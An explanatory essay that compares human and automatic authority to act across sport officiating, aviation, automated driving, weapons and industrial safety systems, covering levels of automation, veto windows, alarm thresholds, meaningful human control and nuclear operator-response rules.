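# Who should have the authority to act: people and automatic systems in sport officiating, transport and industrial control

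## What it means to give a machine the authority to act

Sport, transport and industry all rely on automatic systems that each detect one kind of problem. At a major athletics meeting, sensors in the starting blocks measure when each sprinter pushes off. If a sprinter seems to have started too soon, the equipment alerts the starter, the official who decides whether to call the runners back. A nuclear reactor has sensors for pressure, temperature and other conditions. When certain readings pass a set limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator's approval.

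Both systems detect, but only the reactor's has the authority to act, which is the power to trigger a consequence (such as a recall, braking or a shutdown) without anyone else's approval. Engineers have argued for decades about where a machine should have that power. Most of their vocabulary comes from cockpits, control rooms and remotely operated vehicles, but it applies surprisingly well to running tracks and tennis courts.

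### Four functions

The early debate treated authority as a division of labour between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (responding quickly, repeating a routine without tiring). Parts of the list are now out of date. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories where Fitts put people ahead. A more serious problem is that such a list encourages designers to assign a whole job to either people or machines, even though a job like "prevent collisions" has several parts.

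In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The engineer Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses the example of the collision-avoidance system on airliners. The system tracks other aircraft, works out whether a collision is coming, picks a manoeuvre and announces it to the pilots, for example as "climb, climb, climb". In the version Inagaki describes, the system had no connection to the flight controls, so the pilots carried out the climb themselves. It performed nearly all of the first two functions and recommended an action for the third, but had no authority to act.

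A committee of the US National Research Council favoured a similar division for future air traffic control. It supported heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, with exceptions for some decision aids.

The first two functions can also do harm. Inagaki describes an engine fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but the aircraft delays the fire bell until it has climbed to a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots are committed to flying. The designers had a good reason for the delay, since the bell could distract the crew at a critical moment. But the filter determines what the pilots know, and they can only make decisions about what they know.

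### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, which Inagaki reproduces.

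| Level | What the computer does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Person |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Person |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Person |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Machine |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Machine |
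| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Machine |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Machine |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person | Machine |

Most of the argument concerns the middle of the table, where each level has everyday examples. A navigation app that proposes a faster route, which the driver can take or ignore, is at level 4. A computer that installs an update when the owner clicks "yes" is at level 5. Some phones can detect a car crash and will call the emergency services after a countdown unless the owner cancels, which is level 6. The countdown is a veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop an action that the machine will otherwise carry out. A bank's computer that blocks a suspicious card payment and then texts the customer is at level 7. An airbag is at level 10 because it inflates within a few hundredths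 of a second and the people in the car cannot stop it.

The important division is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, as Inagaki notes, the person remains the final authority, and from level 6 upwards a design breaks the principle of "human-centred automation", which reserves the final decision for people. The two levels can look almost the same to the operator, with the same message and the same few seconds to respond. If nobody responds, a machine at level 6 goes ahead, while one at level 5 does nothing. The crash-detecting phone has to go ahead without a response because its owner may be unconscious.

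Some real systems are hard to assign to a level. Inagaki puts at level 6 a device for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. Inagaki describes no cancel button, and the pilot keeps control by pulling up first, so the device could reasonably be placed at level 7. The choice matters little here, since both levels lie on the same side of the line.

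A machine can also operate at more than one level, and the mode its users choose can determine whether it has the authority to act. Inagaki cites Aegis, a naval defence system with several modes. In one, the weapon-delivery process runs automatically but a sailor must still press the fire button. In another, the system defends the ship without anyone's intervention, because an attack may leave too little time for the crew to complete their tasks.

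The scale does not show which level to choose. Critics have complained about this, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says the scale was not originally intended as design guidance. One direct comparison of levels shows why a general ranking would be hard to produce. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, with the automation at levels 5, 6 and 7 and with varying assumptions about how reliable the operators and machines were. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. These results deserve some caution because they come from modelled operators, not real ones, but even in the model the best level depended on whether the designer wanted to minimise time or mental load.

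### The time budget

The time available often narrows the choice between a person and a machine before any principle does. The time budget runs from the moment a problem can be detected to the last moment at which action still helps. A person can act in time only if they can notice the signal, understand it, decide what to do and make the first movement within that budget.

If an engine fails on the runway, the rule is to stop below a certain speed and, above it, to take off and return for an emergency landing. According to Inagaki, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, judge whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles. Pilots have slightly longer to respond to the collision-avoidance system, and should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of its instruction. An operator who learns that a tank will overflow in twenty minutes has time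 to telephone a colleague. In sport, custom may limit the time more than physics does, since a football referee can review a goal for as long as the competition's rules and the crowd's patience allow.

Write B for the time budget and H for the time the person needs. If H is smaller than B, a person can decide. If H is larger, then insisting on a human decision amounts to deciding that nothing will happen in time. A veto window of length W has to satisfy both conditions at once:

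H ≤ W ≤ B

If the veto window is shorter than H, the person cannot really use the veto, and if it is longer than B, the machine acts too late. So a usable veto window exists only where the person would have had time to decide anyway. Level 6 is still useful because the machine acts when the person doesn't respond, but it can't make human control possible when the budget is half a second.

H also varies. It grows when people are tired, surprised or busy with something else, and at least two of these tend to apply in an emergency. A designer who compares the budget with an average reaction time will misjudge the slow cases, which matter most for safety.

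### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a real event or raise a false alarm when none has occurred. Nearly every detector compares a reading with a threshold, and moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common.

Raising a sensor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed events. Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 in normal running and 2 when there is real trouble, and random noise scatters them around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the sensor misses about 16% of real events and raises a false alarm in about 16% of normal checks. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts false alarms to about 7% but increases misses to about 31%. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts misses to about 7% but increases false alarms to about 31%. Reducing both requires a better sensor or a second reading before the alarm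 goes off, and a second reading uses up some of the time available to act.

The problem is worse when real trouble is rare. If trouble occurs once in a thousand checks, the same sensor with its threshold at 1 will give nearly 160 false alarms for every real event, and it will catch about five in six of the real events. Almost every alarm will be false, even though the sensor works as designed.

The threshold for acting should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, acting does less harm on average than not acting whenever the probability of a real event exceeds F / (F + M). This threshold is one in two if the harms are equal, and about one in a thousand if a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm. A reactor's protection system can therefore be right to shut the plant down on evidence far too weak to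 justify disqualifying a sprinter.

The effect of a false alarm depends on whether the machine has the authority to act. Inagaki mentions that the collision-avoidance system occasionally orders unnecessary manoeuvres, and that pilots may disregard an order when they are sure it is wrong. When a person decides whether to act on an alarm, a false one takes up some of their attention, provided that they check it rather than simply going along with the machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias. If the machine acts by itself, a false alarm causes a needless action, such as a shutdown or a car braking hard on an empty road.

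### Authority, ability and responsibility

People often use the word "control" to cover ability, authority and responsibility. Ability is having what the job requires, including skill, information and enough time. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. An employer or a rulebook assigns it beforehand, and an inquiry or a court may review it afterwards. Researchers still use the distinction, and *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) stresses that capability, authority, control and responsibility need to be consistent with one another.

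A person can easily have one of ability, authority and responsibility without another. A co-pilot may be able to land the aircraft while the captain has the authority to take over. A night-shift operator has responsibility without authority if his contract makes him answerable for a process he has no means of stopping, and most people would call that unfair. A driver who has the right to override an emergency braking system, but reacts a second too late to do so, has authority without ability.

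A sensible rule of thumb is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. Machines don't fit this rule well. A machine can have the ability, and its designers can give it the authority, but it can't be held accountable, so the responsibility has to fall on people, whether they built the machine, bought it, set its threshold or were sitting in front of it. When a protection system shuts down a reactor, it is partly applying a threshold that engineers chose without time pressure, possibly years earlier, in place of a decision that an operator would have had to make in a hurry.

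### What differs from case to case

Whether an action can be undone helps explain why an arrangement that suits one field looks reckless or fussy in another. An umpire can order a point replayed, and operators can restart a reactor at some expense, but nobody can undo a collision. The effects of inaction matter too. Shutting a reactor down is reversible, but failing to shut it down may not be, which favours acting early on weak evidence. Disqualifying an athlete from a final is nearly the opposite case, because the organisers can rarely rerun the race under the same conditions, while letting a doubtful start stand injures nobody.

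The other feature is whether the question calls for measurement or judgement. A good enough camera can show whether a ball crossed a line, but a sharper picture may not settle whether a tackle was reckless, because that depends on a standard people have to interpret. Many cases involve both. An engine sensor provides a measurement, but the pilot still has to work out what it means, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can, as Inagaki observes, produce symptoms much like those of a failed engine. Similarly, a starting-block sensor measures force against the block, while the rule it is used to enforce is about whether the athlete started too early.

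There are three competing views on who should have the authority to act. The first, the human-decides view, is that machines may detect and advise, but a person must make the final decision. The second, the machine-acts view, is that a machine should act without waiting for a person when the task is narrow and well specified. The third, the divided-authority view, is that authority should pass between person and machine depending on the situation and how much time is left to act.

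## The case for a human final decision

People who want a human to make the final decision usually begin with responsibility. If an airliner crashes, the captain has to answer for it, so the captain should have authority over everything that affects the flight. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who helped set up a confidential system for reporting aviation incidents, developed this idea into the design philosophy of human-centred automation.

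In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) set out to supply a "scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the machine. The US airlines' trade association had complained that nobody had one. Accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen during the ten years in which airlines had flown highly automated aircraft with two-person crews. Far fewer crews had flown sound aircraft into the ground since ground-proximity alarms came into service in 1975, and Billings gave the alarms much of the credit. But he also saw a new class of accident. In some cases the equipment worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances, and in others the crew relied on a warning that never came.

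Billings's premise is that the human operator is responsible for the outcome, and his axiom is that the operator must therefore be in command, with full authority over the automation and the means to intervene. It follows, he argues, that pilots must be involved in a process to command it, must have information about it to be involved, and must be able to predict a machine's behaviour to monitor it. The machine should also monitor the pilot, because people make mistakes too. Dekker, who had been Billings's research assistant, later restated these principles for air traffic control in *Human-centred automation for ATM*.

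The step from premise to axiom relies on the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority. An airline can satisfy this rule by giving captains authority over everything they are responsible for, or by shifting some of their responsibility to whoever designed the machine. Billings assumed that responsibility would stay with the pilots, which was reasonable for an airliner in 1991. It is much less obvious that responsibility should stay with someone asleep in an automated car.

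In his later book, *Aviation Automation*, Billings traced the main problems to the automation's complexity, autonomy and opacity, and to the tight coupling that lets a change in one part affect others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drew on both works for its design standard. The FAA's *Automation* (2003) instructs designers to automate to support the user, not simply because the technology is available.

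### What makes control meaningful

Billings wrote about cockpits, where the person in command is easy to identify. With an automated car, the driver, manufacturer, software supplier and regulator might each have some control over what it does. The theory of meaningful human control is the most developed attempt to say what control requires in such cases. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 promoted it from 2013, as Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) recount in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*.

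Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based the theory on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. In that account, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to leave the house, because the process that governs their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the account to processes that run partly through machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

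The first, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Giving the right answer most of the time is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies very well, until someone noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

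A car may be able to complete a whole trip by itself but still need its driver to watch the road and take over when an alarm sounds. The driver, the legislature and other road users all want it not to hit lorries. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white lorry as sky. The theory allows for some margin of error, so one such mistake doesn't show that a car fails the tracking condition, but a regular inability to recognise pale lorries against a bright sky would, however many dark lorries the car had avoided.

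The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designed or uses it, understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That responsibility can come from an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be unable to drive properly when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, drivers of the automated car have a duty to find out, before they rely on it, whether it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, and its designers have a duty to make that possible. If advertising persuaded the driver that the car needed no help, and nobody explained what the alarm could and couldn't detect, responsibility for a crash may trace back past the driver to the company.

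Both conditions are rather abstract. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, complained that the existing formulations were also ambiguous. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to bring them closer to practice with four properties that designers can work on, and used a car much like the one above as a test case:

1. **An explicit moral domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can operate. Designers should also specify where it ought to operate, given the values at stake, and keep it within those bounds.
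2. **Compatible pictures of the situation.** The driver and the car need matching representations of the task and of each other's limits. If each proceeds as though the other were in control, nobody is.
3. **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** The driver needs enough time, skill and awareness to use the power to take over. A car that waits until the last second to sound the alarm removes the ability and leaves the responsibility.
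4. **Explicit links to human decisions.** People who make morally significant choices about the system should know at the time that they are doing so, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the choices behind it.

Final authority alone does not satisfy the third property if the driver has stopped paying attention or has lost the necessary skill through lack of practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making such a driver the scapegoat when something goes wrong. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together, and do not specify how much of each is enough.

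Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, took a more engineering-based approach. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, extracted nine principles, and arranged them in a general diagram of who can influence an automated system. The machine and its user are at the centre, with designers and trainers around them, and regulators and the wider society further out. People at the centre have proximal control, such as steering or braking, while those further out have distal control, which they exercise by changing the design, the training or the law. One of the principles is redundancy, a backup for when joint control by the user and machine fails. Calvert says the earlier theory lacked this principle.

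An engineer could use the diagram to list everyone who might be able to prevent an accident and check whether each has the knowledge and means to do so. That covers most of the tracing condition. Tracking is harder, as Calvert acknowledges, because someone has to define the relevant human reasons for each system and verify that the machine responds to them. So the framework is much more useful for finding out who is in control than whether the machine does what they would want.

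### Situations nobody foresaw

The theory says what good control would be like, but it doesn't show that a person should make the final decision. For that, supporters of the human-decides view need further arguments. Perhaps the most familiar one goes like this:

1. Designers can prepare a machine only for situations that they foresaw or that its training data covered.
2. Sooner or later, a dangerous situation will arise outside that range.
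3. People can sometimes recognise such a situation and improvise a response.
4. Therefore, a person should have the final decision wherever such situations can arise.

Premise 1 is too strong. A reactor's protection system reacts to high pressure whatever the cause, so it can deal with faults that no designer thought of. This works because the safe action is the same in nearly every case. The premise is much more plausible for a car, because braking hard may be right in one unusual situation and disastrous in another.

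Shipping provides some evidence for premise 3. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe a review of 100 shipping accidents by Wróbel and colleagues, who considered how each might have gone if the ship had been autonomous. The reviewers judged that groundings would have been less likely, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences because nobody would have been on board to deal with them. These judgements about hypothetical voyages can't settle much, but they do suggest that people are most valuable once something has gone wrong, when someone has to fight the fire or get the passengers off. That is a good reason to have a crew, but a weaker reason to require the crew to approve each change of course.

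Premise 3 also depends on the person being ready. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers of automated vehicles took from 2 to 26 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26. Operators of systems that automatically hold a ship in position described their work to researchers as "99% boredom and 1% panic", with many alarms sounding at once during the panic. These operators have little chance to use their human flexibility well.

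A human final decision is easier to defend in sport. If a photographer drops a camera just before the gun and a sprinter flinches, the starter can hear the camera fall, while the sensor in the block measures only the sprinter's push against it. The starter also has time to think, because the race can be restarted.

Even where the premises hold, they support a narrower conclusion. If people are better only in unforeseen situations, they need the power to intervene then. It doesn't follow that they should also decide the thousands of ordinary cases, where the machine may well be more accurate.

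### Reasons for the person harmed

The next argument is about what people owe one another, and it would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes:

1. People whom a decision harms have a claim to reasons for it, from someone who can answer to them.
2. A machine can't answer to anyone, even if it can print an explanation.
3. Therefore, a person should make decisions that harm people.

Abbink and colleagues describe the underlying disagreement between philosophers who put rights and duties first and those who judge by consequences. The first group asks whether it is acceptable to remove human agency from decisions that affect people. The second may see a duty to replace human operators wherever machines would protect people better, for example by reducing road accidents. An automated car can't be drunk, and it would be odd to tell the family of a drunk driver's victim that, because a human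 made the decision, they could at least ask for reasons.

The argument is weakest for emergency actions. An airbag keeps passengers from hitting the windscreen, and they need no further reason for it to deploy. The argument is stronger when a person is being judged, as when an official disqualifies an athlete or a company rejects a job applicant. Yet having a person decide doesn't guarantee that anyone can give reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine a company that uses software to score video interviews, where neither the candidates nor the employer get an explanation of the scores. A manager who merely signs off the resulting list has formally made the decision, but can't tell a rejected candidate much about the reasons for it.

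There is also a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion, because the person who answers for a decision need not be the one who made it at the time. If a federation sets a limit for false starts and a machine enforces it, its officials can explain to a disqualified sprinter why they chose that limit. They are the right people to answer her if she thinks the limit is unreasonable, but if she accepts the limit and thinks her case was exceptional, she needs someone with the discretion to make an exception. This difference seems to matter most, because the argument supports human decisions where individual circumstances ought to count, but only accountable rule-making where they ought not to.

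### Faults that repeat

A single referee with poor eyesight spoils a few matches, but a fault in software that every stadium uses could spoil them all on the same afternoon. This suggests a third argument:

1. Machines that run the same software share its faults, and repeat an error wherever the same conditions occur.
2. A person who decides each case will catch some of these errors and can raise the alarm.
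3. Therefore, requiring a human decision limits the damage before someone corrects the fault.

Premise 2 is plausible partly because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Researchers have found inputs that fool image-recognition systems but would not fool a person. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) therefore assign people the role of a fail-safe in military decisions, though they add that automation bias may well weaken this role.

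The argument can hold even when the reviewer is very inattentive. Suppose a fault causes 20 wrong decisions a day, and a reviewer who has got used to agreeing with the system catches only one error in twenty. On average, 19 wrong decisions a day still go through, which is very poor protection for the people affected. But the chance that the reviewer catches at least one error is about 64% on the first day, and about 95% by the end of the third. If the reviewer reports that error and someone investigates, the fault can be found fairly quickly.

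That calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing each error. This is false if the fault produces results that look normal on the reviewer's screen, because the reviewer will then miss the twentieth error for the same reason as the first. People can also share faults, particularly when they have had the same training or work under the same targets.

An inspector who checks a sample of decisions after the machine has acted could discover a fault in the machine almost as soon as a person who reviews every decision beforehand, without delaying the correct ones. This looks like the better arrangement for reversible actions. If the actions can't be undone, checking afterwards comes too late for the first victims, and the case for asking a person beforehand is stronger, provided that the person has time to check.

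### Approval in a second or two

The main objection to giving a person the final decision is that there is often too little time to make one. A person who must approve an action within a second or two can do little except agree or fail to respond. That person decides in name only, and the system may be worse than one without a human decision-maker, because everyone else believes that somebody is checking.

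Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two sources of time pressure, one of which is the situation itself. A nuclear missile, for example, typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. They doubt that processing warning data faster would give leaders more time to decide, as some people hope, because the leaders would need extra time to verify the machine's output before acting on something so grave.

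In other cases an organisation creates the pressure. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press investigations into the Israeli military's alleged use of software to propose bombing targets in Gaza. According to unnamed sources, the number of proposed targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. No physical constraint required the officer to decide that quickly. A factory could create similar pressure by giving an operator more automated recommendations an hour than the operator has time to read, and a sports league could do so by demanding that video reviews never delay the broadcast.

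The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If managers have sped up human decisions, they can slow them down again, so the objection is to management and doesn't defeat the case for letting people decide. But no manager can lengthen the second or two that a pilot has after an engine fails on the runway.

Incentives can make human approval a formality even when there is enough time for review, because a cautious employee will learn to approve whatever the machine recommends. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who wrongly overrides the machine will take the blame personally, while someone who follows bad advice can blame the machine.

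### Control in advance

Theorists of meaningful human control reply to the objection that they never thought a human in the loop was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person can be present, and able to affect part of what a system does, without being in control of it. They give the example of someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. This person does not make the system any more responsive to reasons, and may not understand the system well enough for responsibility to be traced back to them.

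Neither condition requires anyone to approve an action at the time, a consequence of this reply that some supporters of the human-decides view may not welcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons in every circumstance, so long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. A reactor's protection system could therefore qualify, even though it has the authority to act, if the engineers who set its limits understood it and knew they were answerable for it. They would then be controlling it in advance, through those limits.

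In the debate on weapons, some writers think that commanders can exercise meaningful control through careful procedures for choosing targets and weapons, while others insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Calvert describes a set of policies from the same debate. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system to an operational box, within which it can act. Under "supervised autonomy", people watch throughout and intervene when necessary, and under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. A driverless shuttle that may run only on one mapped route at low speed is a civilian example of boxed autonomy. Its passengers do not approve any of its actions, but the people who drew the route and set the speed have removed most of the situations in which it could do serious harm.

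When people control a system by setting its limits in advance, they can take account only of what they know at the time, so the argument from unforeseen situations applies to them too. Two measures partly address this weakness, though neither helps much in the first accident of a new kind. Designers can have the system detect when it is leaving the conditions it was built for and fall back to something safe, such as slowing to a stop. They can also revise the limits as experience accumulates, which Calvert calls distal updating.

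Another worry is that the theory now permits too much. Almost any well-designed machine responds to somebody's reasons, and almost any company can name an engineer who understood it. If that were enough, "meaningful human control" would mean little more than good engineering. The four properties partly guard against this because they require evidence: a stated domain, a record of who decided what, and people able to act on their responsibilities. A manufacturer that can't say who chose its car's braking threshold, or why, would not satisfy the fourth property even if the car had an excellent safety record.

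The view that people should make the final decision has a strict form, in which a person approves each action, and a looser form, in which people set limits and a machine acts within them. The looser form can work when there is very little time to act, but only if someone can express the relevant considerations as limits beforehand. Engineers can do this for reactor pressure, but nobody has managed it for reckless tackles in football, where the referee has to weigh speed, intent and danger in a combination that may be new. Players can wait a minute for that decision, so a person has time to make it.

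## The case for letting the machine act

It is much easier to write a rule for the pressure in a tank than for a reckless tackle. Engineers know how much pressure the steel can take, they can measure the pressure continuously, and they know that closing the inlet will stop it from rising. Many engineers in process safety, nuclear power and railways think the machine should act on its own in tasks like this. They argue that if people can specify the dangerous condition and already know the safe action, waiting for someone's approval adds a delay and another way for the protection to fail.

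### From sensor to valve

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text for Norwegian engineering students, uses the example of a tank that separates gas from liquid. An ordinary control system runs the tank by adjusting its valves. If an outlet valve closes when it shouldn't, pressure builds up and the tank could explode. Engineers therefore add a safety instrumented function, a separate chain of equipment with a single job:

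1. A sensor measures the pressure in the tank.
2. A logic solver, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a limit that engineers have set.
3. If the reading is over the limit, the logic solver sends a command to a valve, which closes the inlet. In an electrical system, the last link might be a breaker that cuts the power.

Engineers call this action a trip. The operators learn of it from an alarm, but nobody has to approve it, which puts it at level 7 on the ten-level scale.

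A separate chain is useful even though the control system could also close the inlet, because the control system may have caused the trouble. Lundteigen explains that engineers usually assume in their calculations that a control system will fail to stop at least one in ten of the dangerous events that start elsewhere, and that they give it no credit for stopping events it caused.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the rules for designing safety functions. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, covers all industries, and manufacturers are its main users. IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Before specialists design a safety function, they look for what could go wrong. In a common type of workshop, they go through the plant section by section, combining words such as "pressure" and "flow" with words such as "more", "none"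 and "reverse", and ask what would cause each combination and what would happen next. They then write down what the function must do in plain sentences such as "the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure".

### How often the protection may fail

A trip can fail too, because a sensor can drift and a valve can stick. Engineers call each occasion when the function needs to act a demand, and the average chance that it won't work is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The standards have four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face less than one demand a year, the levels correspond to these ranges:

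| SIL | PFD | Reduction in dangerous events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

In one version of Lundteigen's example, the outlet valve closes by mistake once a year, and the owner will accept one dangerous overpressure in a thousand years. A trip that fails 1 time in 100 when needed and a mechanical relief valve that fails 1 time in 10 would together meet that target. The owner then has to keep checking the assumptions. If parts fail more often in service than assumed, staff must either replace them with better ones or test them more often to find stuck valves sooner.

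The probability of failure on demand (PFD) doesn't capture every kind of failure. If someone enters the wrong pressure limit, the trip will be useless however good the hardware is. Each safety integrity level (SIL) therefore also sets requirements for how people design, program and check the function. Simple programs are easier to verify completely. Lundteigen cites a safety controller whose manufacturer, ABB, bans loops, a basic programming tool, from safety programs written in one of its languages.

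An operator who answers an alarm can also count as protection, but gets less credit. With an ordinary alarm, the operator's response counts for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Under *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from EEMUA, an industry association whose guidance covers alarm systems, anyone who claims a larger reduction must design the alarm to safety integrity level (SIL) 1 or higher. The probability of failure on demand must then be below 0.1, including the operator's own failures.

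### A person as backup or as gatekeeper

Suppose that pressure in a plant rises dangerously once every ten years and causes an accident unless an operator or an automatic trip stops it. An operator who hears an alarm fails to act in time 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. With these invented numbers, the accident rate depends heavily on how the plant combines the operator and the trip.

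| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Trip alone | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Trip, with the operator as an independent backup | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Trip that needs the operator's approval | 0.109 | 0.0109 |

The bottom two rows have the same operator and equipment, but the approval requirement leads to more than a hundred times as many accidents. When the operator and the trip back each other up, an accident happens only if both fail. Requiring approval means that both must work to prevent an accident, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is slightly worse than having no trip at all. People who want to keep the operator involved in emergency shutdowns should therefore let the operator start one, but not require the operator's approval for an automatic one.

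The figure of 0.0001 holds only if the operator and the trip share no cause of failure. Suppose the alarm and the trip use the same sensor, which accounts for half of the trip's failures. On 1 demand in 200, the sensor will fail, so the trip won't work and the operator won't hear an alarm. Accidents then rise to about 0.00055 a year, more than five times the figure in the table. The operator now prevents less than half of the accidents that would happen with the trip alone, rather than nine in ten. A shared power supply could also disable both the alarm and the trip, as could a technician who wrongly calibrates two separate sensors on the same afternoon.

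The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed a larger gap in reliability between people and machines when it considered automating more of reactor operators' work. Its 1982 analysis, described in NRC's *Item B-17*, assumed that automatic controls fail about 1 time in 10,000, while trained operators fail about 1 time in 100 in the stressful period just after an accident begins and 1 time in 1,000 later on. The staff described the uncertainties as very large.

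Even so, the estimated benefit was modest. Automating half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones would have prevented less than one core melt per million years of reactor operation, at a cost of about $72 million across 143 plants. One reason is that operators were responsible for only about a tenth of the early actions, which benefit most from automation, and the rest were already automatic. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The case for automating an action depends on how much risk remains, as well as on whether the operator or the machine is more reliable.

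### Half an hour without the operators

Nuclear engineers also have rules for how long a plant must cope without operator help. In the United States, the main standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The first edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum times that designers had to allow before they could count on an operator to act. If an accident left less time, they had to make the action automatic or redesign the system. The times deliberately included a safety margin, and, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a working group later compared them with industry data. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and track the time each manual action needs.

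Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), that a power reactor should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after control room staff learn that a safety system has to act. Western European regulators have a similar rule but count the time from the event itself. In its guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

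ONR bases the half hour on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. It acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. An operator might be able to diagnose a fault and press the right button within five minutes, but a designer still shouldn't rely on it, because the risk of error is highest in those minutes. The designer has to consider that risk as well as whether a person can react in the time available.

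The guidance allows exceptions. A crane driver might reasonably get less than 30 minutes, because he or she is already paying attention to the load, can easily see the few things that might go wrong, and always responds to them by stopping the crane. The rule also allows operators to start a safety system before it starts itself, and to step in if it fails. But they should not be able to stop or weaken a system that is responding correctly to a continuing danger, as operators did at Three Mile Island in 1979 when they cut back cooling that had started automatically.

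Nuclear plant owners have sometimes tried to rely on operators more than regulators would accept. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the NRC warned that more plants had recently been counting on operators in place of automatic systems, or changing how quickly operators had to respond. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank after a leak, and the crew must switch them to recirculated water as the tank runs low. For a small leak, the owner's revised procedure allowed 11.3 minutes for the switch, which involved more than ten manual actions. The owner had no adequate evidence that this was enough time if a particular valve failed to close, partly because its simulator couldn't reproduce that failure. The NRC allows operators to bring a plant to a safe condition, but does not accept their actions as a substitute for automatic protection of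 the plant's safety limits.

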